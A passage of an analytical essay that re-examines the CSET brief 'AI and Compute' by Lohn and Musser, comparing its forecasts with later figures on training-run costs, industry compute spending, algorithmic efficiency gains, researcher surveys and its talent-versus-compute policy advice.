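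Forecasts from inside the industry were also too high. Cottier and colleagues cite an April 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to lead Anthropic, expected developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. GPT-4.5 probably cost less than half that. Anthropic was spending much less on each model. Epoch AI quotes Amodei as saying that one Claude model had cost "a few $10M's to train", and it used a similar remark to estimate that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

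Anthropic's training runs seem to have stayed modest since then. Jared Kaplan, whose scaling law Lohn and Musser had used, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, according to a Twitter clarification cited by the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

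A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, less than a third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

### What else the companies bought

AI companies' spending on compute grew while the cost of the largest known training run stayed flat. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the 2026 rate of about $108 million a day, a day and a half of spending would pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

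Much of the difference goes to research. Before a final run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data with existing models and train models that they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released from that work cost about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of the $5 billion. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the $480 million.

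The $5 billion figure is partly a guess, based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, the total would be $4 billion, and final runs would make up 12 percent of it.

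Denain and Wu then looked for the same pattern in two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million. A company that can copy what the leaders have already found should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's does not. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments waste more chip time on waiting and failed jobs.

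In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute as on its final training runs. Cottier and colleagues had estimated a ratio of 1.2 to 4, though OpenAI's total also covered basic research. A developer can therefore multiply its research budget without enlarging its largest run. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Each earlier numbered generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before it.

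The rest of the money goes to serving users, and this share has been growing with revenue. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's filing for a stock-market listing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times that of a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure costs were 58 percent of that revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter.

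Higher prices caused part of the increase. Compute under short-term commitments cost Anthropic significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and the company gave this as the main reason for its $567 million operating loss. Short-term commitments made up $5 billion of the quarter's bill, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. Anthropic has been signing longer contracts to avoid these prices. Its total spending commitments had reached $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is almost twice the sum that Lohn and Musser thought no one would pay for a single model, but the contracts cover many years and all of Anthropic's uses for its chips.

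### Spending on Apollo's scale

The largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports spending of $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and an expected total of over $1 trillion for 2027.

US GDP in 2026 is around $32 trillion, so $700 billion is about 2.2 percent of it. Lohn and Musser mistakenly gave the same share for a year of the Apollo program, which actually peaked at 0.4 percent. The comparison with GDP is loose because the companies build some of their data centres abroad, and Axios notes that the total includes leases, power contracts and upkeep.

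It is tempting to conclude that Lohn and Musser were wrong about what people would pay for AI. But their claim concerned the cost of one training run, and this money buys equipment that several companies will use for years, for thousands of different jobs. Suppose that hardware makes up 80 percent of the $700 billion and that a developer trains one model for 100 days on a tenth of it. At the rate of depreciation that Cottier and colleagues use, the chips lose about 9 percent of their value in that time:

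$700 billion × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.09 ≈ $5 billion

Such a run would cost ten times as much as Grok 4's, but still only about 1 percent of $450 billion. The investors also expect to earn the money back from customers, which nobody expected of Apollo. An industry can therefore spend more each year than Apollo cost, even if no one is willing to spend that much on a single model.

The small size of actual runs doesn't confirm the claim either. The most expensive known run cost the equivalent of 0.07 percent of the industry's investment in 2026, so developers stopped increasing the cost of single runs, at least in public, when they were far below the limit of what anyone would pay. They had other uses for the chips. *The Epoch Brief* describes an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to serve tokens to users is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about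 tenfold. A company that uses a large cluster for a three-month training run therefore gives up the revenue it could have earned by serving users.

Berg and Ho asked how large a training run could get if a government removed these competing uses. They imagined a US project that takes over private companies' AI hardware and spends a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's or the Apollo program's at its height. For the larger case they used 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion a year. That percentage is the share of GDP that went to all of NASA at the time, about twice the share that went to Apollo itself.

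They multiplied three years of such spending by the amount of computing that a dollar buys:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The first 0.8 is the share spent on hardware, and the sum in brackets covers three years in which chips improve 1.3-fold a year. The 0.4 is utilisation, and the final 2 assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as 16-bit. A second calculation, based on projected Nvidia sales, put the project's hardware at the equivalent of 27 million H100s and its training run at about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The final estimate was 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 400 times Grok 4's. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 until then, it would reach about an eighth of that estimate.

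They thought power would not prevent this. The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. But developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority access to it.

Lohn and Musser had assumed that no one would spend more than the Apollo program did. Berg and Ho calculated what a budget of that size could buy and found that it could fund a training run hundreds of times larger than any so far. The two results are compatible. The 3.4-month doubling trend passes 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about February 2025, nearly three years before the national project could reach that level, so even a government spending at NASA's peak rate could not have sustained the trend. But the same budget would allow several more years of growth at developers' actual pace.

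The run itself would also cost much less than the project. About $590 billion of the three-year budget would go to hardware, which would lose at most about $50 billion in value over 100 days. The government would own the chips afterwards and could use them to train other models.

Money was already the easiest part of the plan to supply. Berg and Ho noted in July 2025 that the project's three-year budget of $732 billion roughly matched what Nvidia's American customers would spend anyway if sales kept growing. The cloud companies' investment in 2026 alone comes close to that amount. But the market spreads the chips across many organisations, and Berg and Ho thought that putting them under one would by itself bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

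They were less sure that anyone could use so much hardware well by 2027. A developer normally tests a new scale with a series of smaller runs, and each has to finish before the next can begin. OpenAI had needed more time and staff than it expected for GPT-4.5, which was around a thousandth of the size. A war over Taiwan is one of the likelier reasons for a government to start such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips.

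## From slower compute growth to advice on algorithms and talent

Most of "AI and Compute" concerns costs and chips, but its purpose was to advise governments. The advice rests on four claims, each of which is supposed to follow from the one before:

1. The compute in the largest training runs cannot keep doubling every 3.4 months.
2. Its growth will therefore slow, and may have slowed already.
3. Progress in AI will then depend more on better algorithms, better hardware designs and methods fitted to particular applications.
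4. Governments that want progress should therefore favour talent over compute.

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last and that growth would slow. But compute has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would multiply by 3,125 in five years, roughly twice the increase between GPT-3 and Grok 4. A developer with that much growth ahead does not need to give up on scale. The claim that progress must come from something other than scale therefore needs separate evidence about how much algorithms contribute and how fast they improve.

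### Algorithms against compute

The brief's main evidence is a comparison between gains in algorithmic efficiency and growth in compute. By 2018, developers could match AlexNet's performance with 1/25 of the operations it had needed in 2012. Over the same period, according to Lohn and Musser, the compute used to train the largest models grew 300,000-fold. They concluded that compute had generally been the larger factor in improving the best models, and that better algorithms and hardware were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute.

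This is an odd basis for advice to rely on algorithms, since it implies that the weaker source of progress must take over as the stronger one falters. Lohn and Musser admitted that the results "may seem bleak". They pointed out that efficiency had been improving throughout the deep learning boom, so researchers would have to improve it even faster to make up for slower compute growth.

A short calculation gives the size of the gap. If algorithms become a times more efficient each year and compute grows c-fold, a developer can do as much as if compute had grown a × c-fold with the old algorithms. Researchers call this product effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the share of its growth that comes from algorithms is

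ln(a) / (ln(a) + ln(c))

A 25-fold gain over six years is about 1.7-fold a year. The table combines that rate and two later estimates with the old and new growth rates for compute.

| Case | Compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brief's figures for 2012 to 2018 | 11.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 20-fold | 18% |
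| Slower compute, same algorithmic progress | 5-fold | 1.7-fold | 9-fold | 25% |
| Slower compute, efficiency up threefold | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 41% |
| Slower compute, efficiency up sixfold | 5-fold | 6-fold | 30-fold | 53% |

On the brief's evidence, slower compute growth would have raised algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute only from 18 to 25 percent, with compute still supplying the rest. For effective compute to keep growing 20-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have had to improve about fourfold a year instead of 1.7-fold. Lohn and Musser thought such fast improvement unlikely, but it may be close to what happened.

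Their example of progress without record-breaking compute was AlphaFold, which they thought had cost tens of thousands of dollars to train, compared with millions for GPT-3. They added that the best image classifier of the time had needed only two days on 512 TPUs. AlphaFold was cheap for 2021 but would have been enormous in 2012. If its "few weeks" of training lasted three weeks, the 16 TPUs could have performed

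16 × 0.42 petaFLOPS × 21 days ≈ 141 petaFLOPS-days

At 40 percent utilisation, this is still about 10,000 times what AlexNet used. A team can make a breakthrough with far less compute than the largest training run, but AlphaFold's team benefited from the growth in compute too.

Lohn and Musser also expected developers to train fewer giant models and spend more effort adapting existing ones. They thought this might explain why GPT-4 was taking so long, since OpenAI seemed to have turned to products such as Codex, a version of GPT-3 that writes programs. OpenAI kept adapting existing models but also trained GPT-4, using about 67 times as much compute as it had for GPT-3.

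### Lohn's second look at scaling

After GPT-4's release, Lohn returned to the subject in *Scaling AI* (2023), estimating how much a larger training budget improves a model's performance. OpenAI had published results for models of several sizes on 23 programming problems. Lohn converted the compute figures into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and converted the scores into the chance that a program works. That chance rose from about 64 percent for a $10 million model to 74 percent for a $100 million one. Extending the curve gave about 80 percent for a billion dollars and 91 percent for a trillion.

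Yet programmers had already reached 94.4 percent on the full set of problems by finding better ways to use GPT-4. Lohn calculated that matching that score through scale alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars, and took this as a sign that ingenuity can outperform investment.

The example is weaker than it looks. No score can exceed 100 percent, so gains on any such test must shrink as models improve, however useful the next model is. The record also depended on GPT-4, which was one of the most expensive models trained up to that time. The adaptations added to the gains from scale, and Lohn expected a larger model with the same adaptations to do better still. Lohn also allowed that small improvements in a model might make valuable or dangerous tasks possible.

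To test whether compute growth had slowed, Lohn took Epoch AI's data and kept only models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. A line with one bend, steeper before it than after, fitted these models far better than a straight line. The bent line was better by 32 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a curve for each extra adjustable number. A difference of 5 to 10 points already counts as strong evidence.

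That result supports the brief's claim that growth had slowed since the 2010s. It does not imply that growth was still slowing in 2023, because it shows a constant growth rate after the initial slowdown. Lohn's other evidence for a continuing slowdown was the lengthening gap between OpenAI's main models, which was about 250 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 500 to GPT-3, and 1,000 to GPT-4. Another doubling would have put GPT-5 in late 2028, but OpenAI released it in 2025. However, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its early release doesn't show that compute growth had sped up.

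*Scaling AI* also looked at demand. In July 2023, models with fewer than a billion parameters dominated downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. The two most popular language models had 110 million and 561 million parameters, and each was downloaded more than 40 million times a month. Meta's smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, had 25 times as many downloads as the one with 65 billion. Lohn noted that the most capable models were proprietary, so people who needed them would not appear in these figures. This is a serious gap because the developers driving up training compute mostly sold access to their models and did not offer them for download.

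Running costs were a better reason to expect restraint. Under the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, a model's running cost grows roughly with the square root of its training cost, so a model that costs 100 times more to train costs about ten times more to run. Lohn expected companies to prefer smaller models trained for longer, and to use large models to teach small ones (distillation). Both would let a company improve its products without increasing parameters to match.

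### How fast algorithms have improved

Lohn and Musser warned that algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than compute, partly because no single test can track it over a long period. Once most models score close to the maximum, a test no longer distinguishes between them.

Ho and colleagues addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by placing models and tests on one scale of ability and difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. They then combined the ability scores with estimates of training compute to separate gains due to more compute from gains due to better software. According to Epoch AI, they found that the training compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

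An earlier estimate from Ho and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year. It covered only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The newer estimate also includes later stages of training, so better methods for those stages may explain part of the difference. At the threefold rate, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, somewhat less than the 20-fold implied by the brief's figures for 2012 to 2018. At the sixfold rate, it grows 30-fold, so better algorithms have more than made up for the slower growth in compute. The comparison is rough because the 25-fold gain was in image recognition, while the threefold and sixfold estimates are for language models.

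MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16- to 60-fold a year, for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least compute used to train a model to each level of ability, so it measures how quickly later developers can reproduce a capability with less compute. One critic replied that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Any competent successor to such a model looks like a huge advance in efficiency. The higher range is therefore useful for judging how soon others can follow the frontier, but the sixfold estimate is a better guide to progress at the frontier itself.

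According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined capabilities index also began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Garfinkel had argued that fast-growing compute was a bad sign for future progress, but progress accelerated even though compute growth did slow.

All these estimates treat algorithms and compute as separate factors, but some algorithms work better with more compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay that draws on a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, gives the transformer as the main example. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older language model design, in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows with scale. A laboratory limited to small training runs would have gained much less from the switch.

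The brief's 25-fold figure measures the drop in compute needed to match the performance of a 2012 model, so it misses any extra advantage that newer methods have at the much larger scale of later models. This dependence on scale also weakens the idea of algorithms as a substitute for compute. If compute had stopped growing in 2018, the measured gains from the transformer would have been smaller too.

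How much smaller is uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. Suppose the company then trains a model with the new algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP, and finds that the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. The gain without extra compute is then 2.5-fold.

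Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much, and that the distortion is therefore small. If so, most of the recent gains would have come even with constant compute. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle this. Lohn and Musser had suggested "mixture of experts", a design that sends each input through only part of a large model, as a way to do more with less compute. Davidson uses the same design as an example of a method that might help little in small runs and a lot in large ones.

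### Claude and the trendline of 2021

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Some of the 2026 Claude models trained with under 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, and backslashN also quotes the remark that many "used considerably less".

The 3.4-month trendline had called for almost this much compute five years earlier. At the end of 2021 it stood at just over a million petaFLOPS-days:

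1,000,000 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The extrapolated trend passed 10^26 FLOP at about the time CSET published the brief. By December 2026 it reached about 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP, some 150,000 times the upper limit Kaplan gave for most Claude models.

Lohn and Musser had started from a run of this size and projected growth in compute that no budget could sustain. Developers never followed that trendline, and by 2026 Anthropic was competing at the frontier with training runs about as large as the projection's starting point. This is strong evidence that progress did not depend on the trendline, and it supports the brief's expectation that better methods would matter more. It also counts against any forecast that predicts a model's ability from its training compute alone.

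Kaplan's figure describes only one company and may not cover Anthropic's largest models. A frontier model in 2026 also needed far more compute than GPT-3, so better algorithms had not made scale unnecessary.

Part of what Kaplan calls algorithmic progress comes from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a worse pretraining result than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 to its 137. The companies measure loss on different text, and the index scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little. Still, the three Claude models improved with almost no change in pretraining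 loss.

Pretraining loss can also fall faster without a matching speedup in capabilities. Radar Digital reports an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capabilities did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress doesn't show when loss and capabilities improve at different rates.

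Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can need less compute to train a given model while wanting much more for research, as OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments shows. The brief covers only the final training run, so readers could not infer from a slowdown there how much compute the search for better algorithms would need.

### The three recommendations

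Lohn and Musser's first recommendation was to develop and attract talent. They wanted the United States to invest in AI and computer science education, become more attractive to immigrants in general, and offer AI researchers more H-1B visas, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners. They reasoned that improving algorithms and coordinating thousands of chips take more expertise than buying chips.

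The recommendation that governments work on talent would make sense even if compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months indefinitely. AI companies already buy chips on a scale that few public programmes could match, so government money adds little to the total. Companies cannot issue visas, however, and they have less reason than governments to pay for education that will also benefit their rivals.

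The second recommendation concerned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed public service to give American researchers computing power, data and training. A federal task force was designing it when the brief came out. Lohn and Musser supported wider access to compute, especially for academics, students and others without budgets in the millions, but they thought the NAIRR could never supply enough compute to keep up with the major research centres. They recommended that it also teach researchers to work with efficient algorithms and large clusters, and promote joint work with fields such as distributed systems and programming languages.

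"AI and Compute" was clearly right about scale. To keep up with the trendline, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would have needed a $450 million training run at the end of 2021. Growth has been slower since then, but the leading companies' yearly spending on compute has still reached tens of billions of dollars. As the report argued, a public resource can still support useful work with moderately sized models.

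Lastly, Lohn and Musser wanted policymakers to encourage the owners of large models to give vetted researchers access, while weighing the risk of misuse. They feared that otherwise a few organisations would control the most important models and fewer people could contribute. This advice is in tension with the rest, because researchers with small budgets would need less help to catch up if compute were losing its importance. They recommended access because they expected occasional, very expensive models to remain the basis for much other research, which gives scale more weight than it has in their headline.

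In his 2024 report for the CNAS think tank, Scharre names Lohn and Musser among the researchers whose analysis he builds on. CSET says a Politico newsletter cited CSET's later survey. Lohn, who co-wrote the brief, also worked at the National Security Council, but that is not evidence that the government adopted the brief's advice.

CSET argued that compute was not "the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were". When Musser gave a public talk on this research in May 2023, CSET said the prevailing view in policy was the opposite of its own, that compute would be the main bottleneck and therefore a convenient lever. The United States had recently restricted exports of advanced chips to slow competitors, and the proposed NAIRR would supply compute at home.

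### What researchers said they lacked

CSET had surveyed researchers to find out whether they saw compute as the bottleneck. It asked them which hardware they used, what had limited their projects and what they would do with more money. According to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the survey ran in June and July of that year, and CSET described the project as a collaboration with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Musser, Gelles and colleagues published the results in April 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*.

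CSET reported that, among more than 400 survey respondents, more named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects they pursued. Lack of data was also a more common reason for rejecting a project than lack of compute. Academics spent less on compute than researchers in industry but reported similar hardware use and similar worries about falling behind. Most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company.

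Other survey answers, however, suggest that compute is an important constraint. Researchers who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it and were more likely to make additional compute their top budget priority. According to *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, more than three quarters of researchers cited insufficient computing power when asked why they had revised projects. Researchers who have already scaled down an idea to fit their hardware may no longer see hardware as a limit, so the survey could understate the importance of compute.

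Gilbert + Tobin also reports that 59 percent of respondents considered compute the main driver of AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40 percent expected it to be the main driver over the next. Many of the others expected algorithms to be the main driver instead, as Lohn and Musser had, and these respondents were closer to the work. CSET warned that researchers might be naturally biased towards seeing research as important.

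*Resource Democratization*, a conference paper from the same project, reports more than 500 participants and also finds greater overall concern about talent and data than about compute. The agreement is reassuring, but both results come from one survey, which CSET completed months before ChatGPT's release.

The survey and the brief address different questions, since "AI and Compute" was about the few most expensive models in the world and most survey respondents worked on other things. In an opinion article for The Hill, Musser argued that a policy meant to help the average researcher should follow that researcher's needs. He asked for proposals that suit the whole field and not only "a few important but anomalous language models". By 2026, those models had become the centre of the industry, and their developers' needs were closer to those of the survey's heavy users.

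Musser also said that governments might still prefer to act on compute because they can buy chips or block their sale quickly, while measures to increase talent can be slow and politically charged. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank IAPS, offers a stronger reason, comparing compute with oil and steel because it is scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful for both the economy and the military. Compute could be the better target for government policy even if talent is the greater constraint on most research, since governments can restrict a shipment of chips more easily than an idea. Better algorithms make controls on compute less effective over time. backslashN drew this conclusion from Kaplan's figures and worried that agreements based on monitoring large clusters would fail if developers could reach dangerous capabilities with less compute.

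### Whether talent can replace compute

The choice between talent and compute assumes that one can stand in for the other. In practice researchers need both, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster of AI progress:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

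Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling compute alone speeds it up by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. Doubling both doubles the rate. If a country had four times as many equally good researchers but no more chips, its progress would be only 2.1 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this equation.

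These exponents support the brief's preference for talent, but only slightly. The formula also favours whichever input is easier to increase. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts of power, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If its research compute grew at the same rate, this growth would have sped up software progress about 1.6-fold a year without any new researchers. To get the same effect from labour alone, OpenAI would have had to expand its research workforce about 2.5-fold each year.

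Tadepalli applied this reasoning to METR's recent assessment of Anthropic. AP (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tadepalli, METR credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli objected that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. If Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent. On this account, extra chips for experiments explain much of the apparent gain in labour.

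Outsiders cannot check the inputs well. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli also inferred the proportional increase in compute from incentives, rather than taking it from Anthropic's accounts.

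AI systems also make it harder to separate research labour from compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that they now delegate hours of work to AI agents. This does not mean they do eight times as much research. But the agents run on chips, so companies now get some of what the formula counts as research labour by buying compute.

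## How AI companies' own trend pieces treated the same limits

In 2018, OpenAI presented the growth in training compute as a reason to prepare for AI systems far beyond existing ones. Lohn and Musser started from the same growth rate in 2022 but advised governments to rely on it less. OpenAI had also named cost as one thing that would end the trend, and its post contained most of the numbers needed for CSET's argument.

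### What would stop the growth

The forecast in OpenAI's 2018 post is only a few paragraphs long. In it, Amodei and Hernandez wrote that cost would "eventually" limit how many chips developers could run in parallel, and that physics would limit how efficient each chip could become. They argued that the trend could continue for now because startups were designing chips for AI and researchers could combine several recent methods for spreading work over more chips. Companies also did most of their neural-network computing for inference, so they could move existing chips to training or afford to buy many more.

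Amodei and Hernandez believed that the hardware for the largest runs had cost "in the single digit millions of dollars". The world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so they concluded that "absolute limits remain far away".

On their own trend, those limits were about five years away. If the hardware for one run cost $5 million and prices stayed constant, the cost would reach the whole world's hardware budget after

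3.4 × log2($1 trillion / $5 million) ≈ 60 months

or in May 2023. Starting from $1 million or $9 million moves the date by less than a year. A run that took just 1 percent of the world's budget would have come in June 2021. The gap between $5 million and $1 trillion is a factor of 200,000, which sounds like plenty of room, but the same post reported that compute had just grown 300,000-fold in under six years.

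By early 2022, Amodei, Hernandez and Kaplan were all at Anthropic. In February, within weeks of the CSET brief, they and others published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which describes why companies would keep building larger models. The paper lists cost and scarce engineering skills as barriers for developers, and contrasts GPT-3's cost of several million dollars with the few thousand that a graduate student had needed to train AlexNet. A footnote cites Lohn and Musser for the view that the growth in compute may not be sustainable, but the paper does not discuss this further.

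Like Lohn and Musser, Ganguli and colleagues compared AI with large scientific projects. They took the $5 billion construction cost of the Large Hadron Collider from the same 2012 Forbes article that gave CSET its $13.25 billion for the Higgs boson search. They argued that governments could afford to give academics the means to train much larger models, since frontier models cost $1 million to $10 million to train. Lohn and Musser had used the comparison to show how quickly the trend would become unaffordable. The two uses are compatible because costs growing at the trend's pace would rise from $10 million to $5 billion within a few years. That is about nine doublings, which would take two and a half years if costs doubled every 3.4 months, or five years at the 3.5-fold yearly growth in cost that Epoch AI later measured.

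### The price of better performance

Neil Thompson, who commented on the CSET brief, had already published a different argument about cost. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues examined how much extra compute each improvement in performance requires, regardless of how fast developers are buying it.

In their theoretical estimate, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. In the very flexible networks they consider, the parameters have to increase along with the examples, so compute grows with the square of the amount of data. Error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples and therefore at least 4² = 16 times the compute.

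Real systems did much worse. Thompson's group collected 1,058 research papers in five areas, including image recognition and translation. On ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test, the computation in one pass through a network grew with about the ninth power of performance. At that rate, halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times as much computation, with a 95 percent interval of 128 to about 15,000 times.

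A second measure, based on the hardware used and the training time, gave a power of about 14. The paper uses this relationship to project the cost of reducing the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 to 5 percent:

(11.5 / 5)^14 ≈ 116,000

A training run that cost about $1 million would then cost about $100 billion. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay this. Like Lohn and Musser, they extrapolated a trend to an absurd cost and concluded that developers would have to find a different approach.

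This argument does not use a doubling time, so the break in the compute trend around 2018 does not affect it. Its dollar figures are much less certain. An exponential curve fits the data about as well and puts the cost of 5 percent error at 10^19 dollars, 100 million times the $100 billion estimate. The group also estimated that three years of algorithmic progress were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held for the best systems, which the group doubted, six years of progress would reduce the $100 billion to $1 billion.

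Lohn and Musser cite Thompson's work only in an endnote about the environmental impact of training. Had they used it in the main text, they could have made an argument about cost that did not rely on the 3.4-month figure.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic drew a more encouraging conclusion from a similar relationship. Scaling laws let a developer estimate in advance how much a larger training run will improve a model's general performance. They argued that this "de-risks" the investment, since a company can compare a known cost with a fairly predictable return. Thompson's group calculated the cost of each improvement but not its earnings, and a steep cost can still be worth paying if the improvement earns enough.

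In the Anthropic paper, Ganguli's team also tested whether language models could predict people's film ratings without special training. Larger models made smaller errors, but the fitted trend implied that a model would need 800 trillion parameters, about 4,600 times as many as GPT-3 has, to match the best specialised system. The team concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models this way for several years, and that it might not be worth the cost even then. They thus treated an absurd extrapolated number as a reason to doubt one product, but did not apply the same reasoning to the growth of compute as a whole.

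### Whether algorithms could make up the difference

Lohn and Musser took their evidence on algorithms from OpenAI too. Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured how far the compute needed to match AlexNet fell as methods improved. By 2019 it had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, according to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020). CSET's 25-fold figure for 2018 comes from the accompanying paper.

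OpenAI compared its 44-fold gain with the 11-fold fall in cost that Moore's law would have produced over the same period, and concluded that algorithms had contributed more than hardware efficiency. Lohn and Musser instead compared their 25-fold gain with the 300,000-fold growth in compute, and concluded that algorithms could not keep up.

Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. Multiplying the gains from algorithms and hardware shows that the cost of an existing capability fell about 480-fold. That product explains little about how developers made the most capable new models, because much of the 300,000-fold growth came from spending more money. Hernandez and Brown warned that their measure also misses new capabilities. The first system with a new ability may depend on a breakthrough that makes an impossible task possible but expensive, which efficiency trends don't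 record.

OpenAI's "AI and Efficiency" found faster gains over shorter periods. The transformer needed 61 times less compute than a translation system from three years earlier. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the compute, and that eightfold gain is not far from the 11.5-fold yearly growth in training compute. Lohn and Musser acknowledged that some areas had briefly improved at nearly that rate, but they doubted that researchers could sustain it.

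OpenAI declined to extrapolate the efficiency trend, saying that a credible forecast would be a substantial project of its own. Hernandez and Brown called their results "a modest update" towards a future with powerful AI. OpenAI had been less cautious about compute two years earlier.

### Who had to justify their forecast

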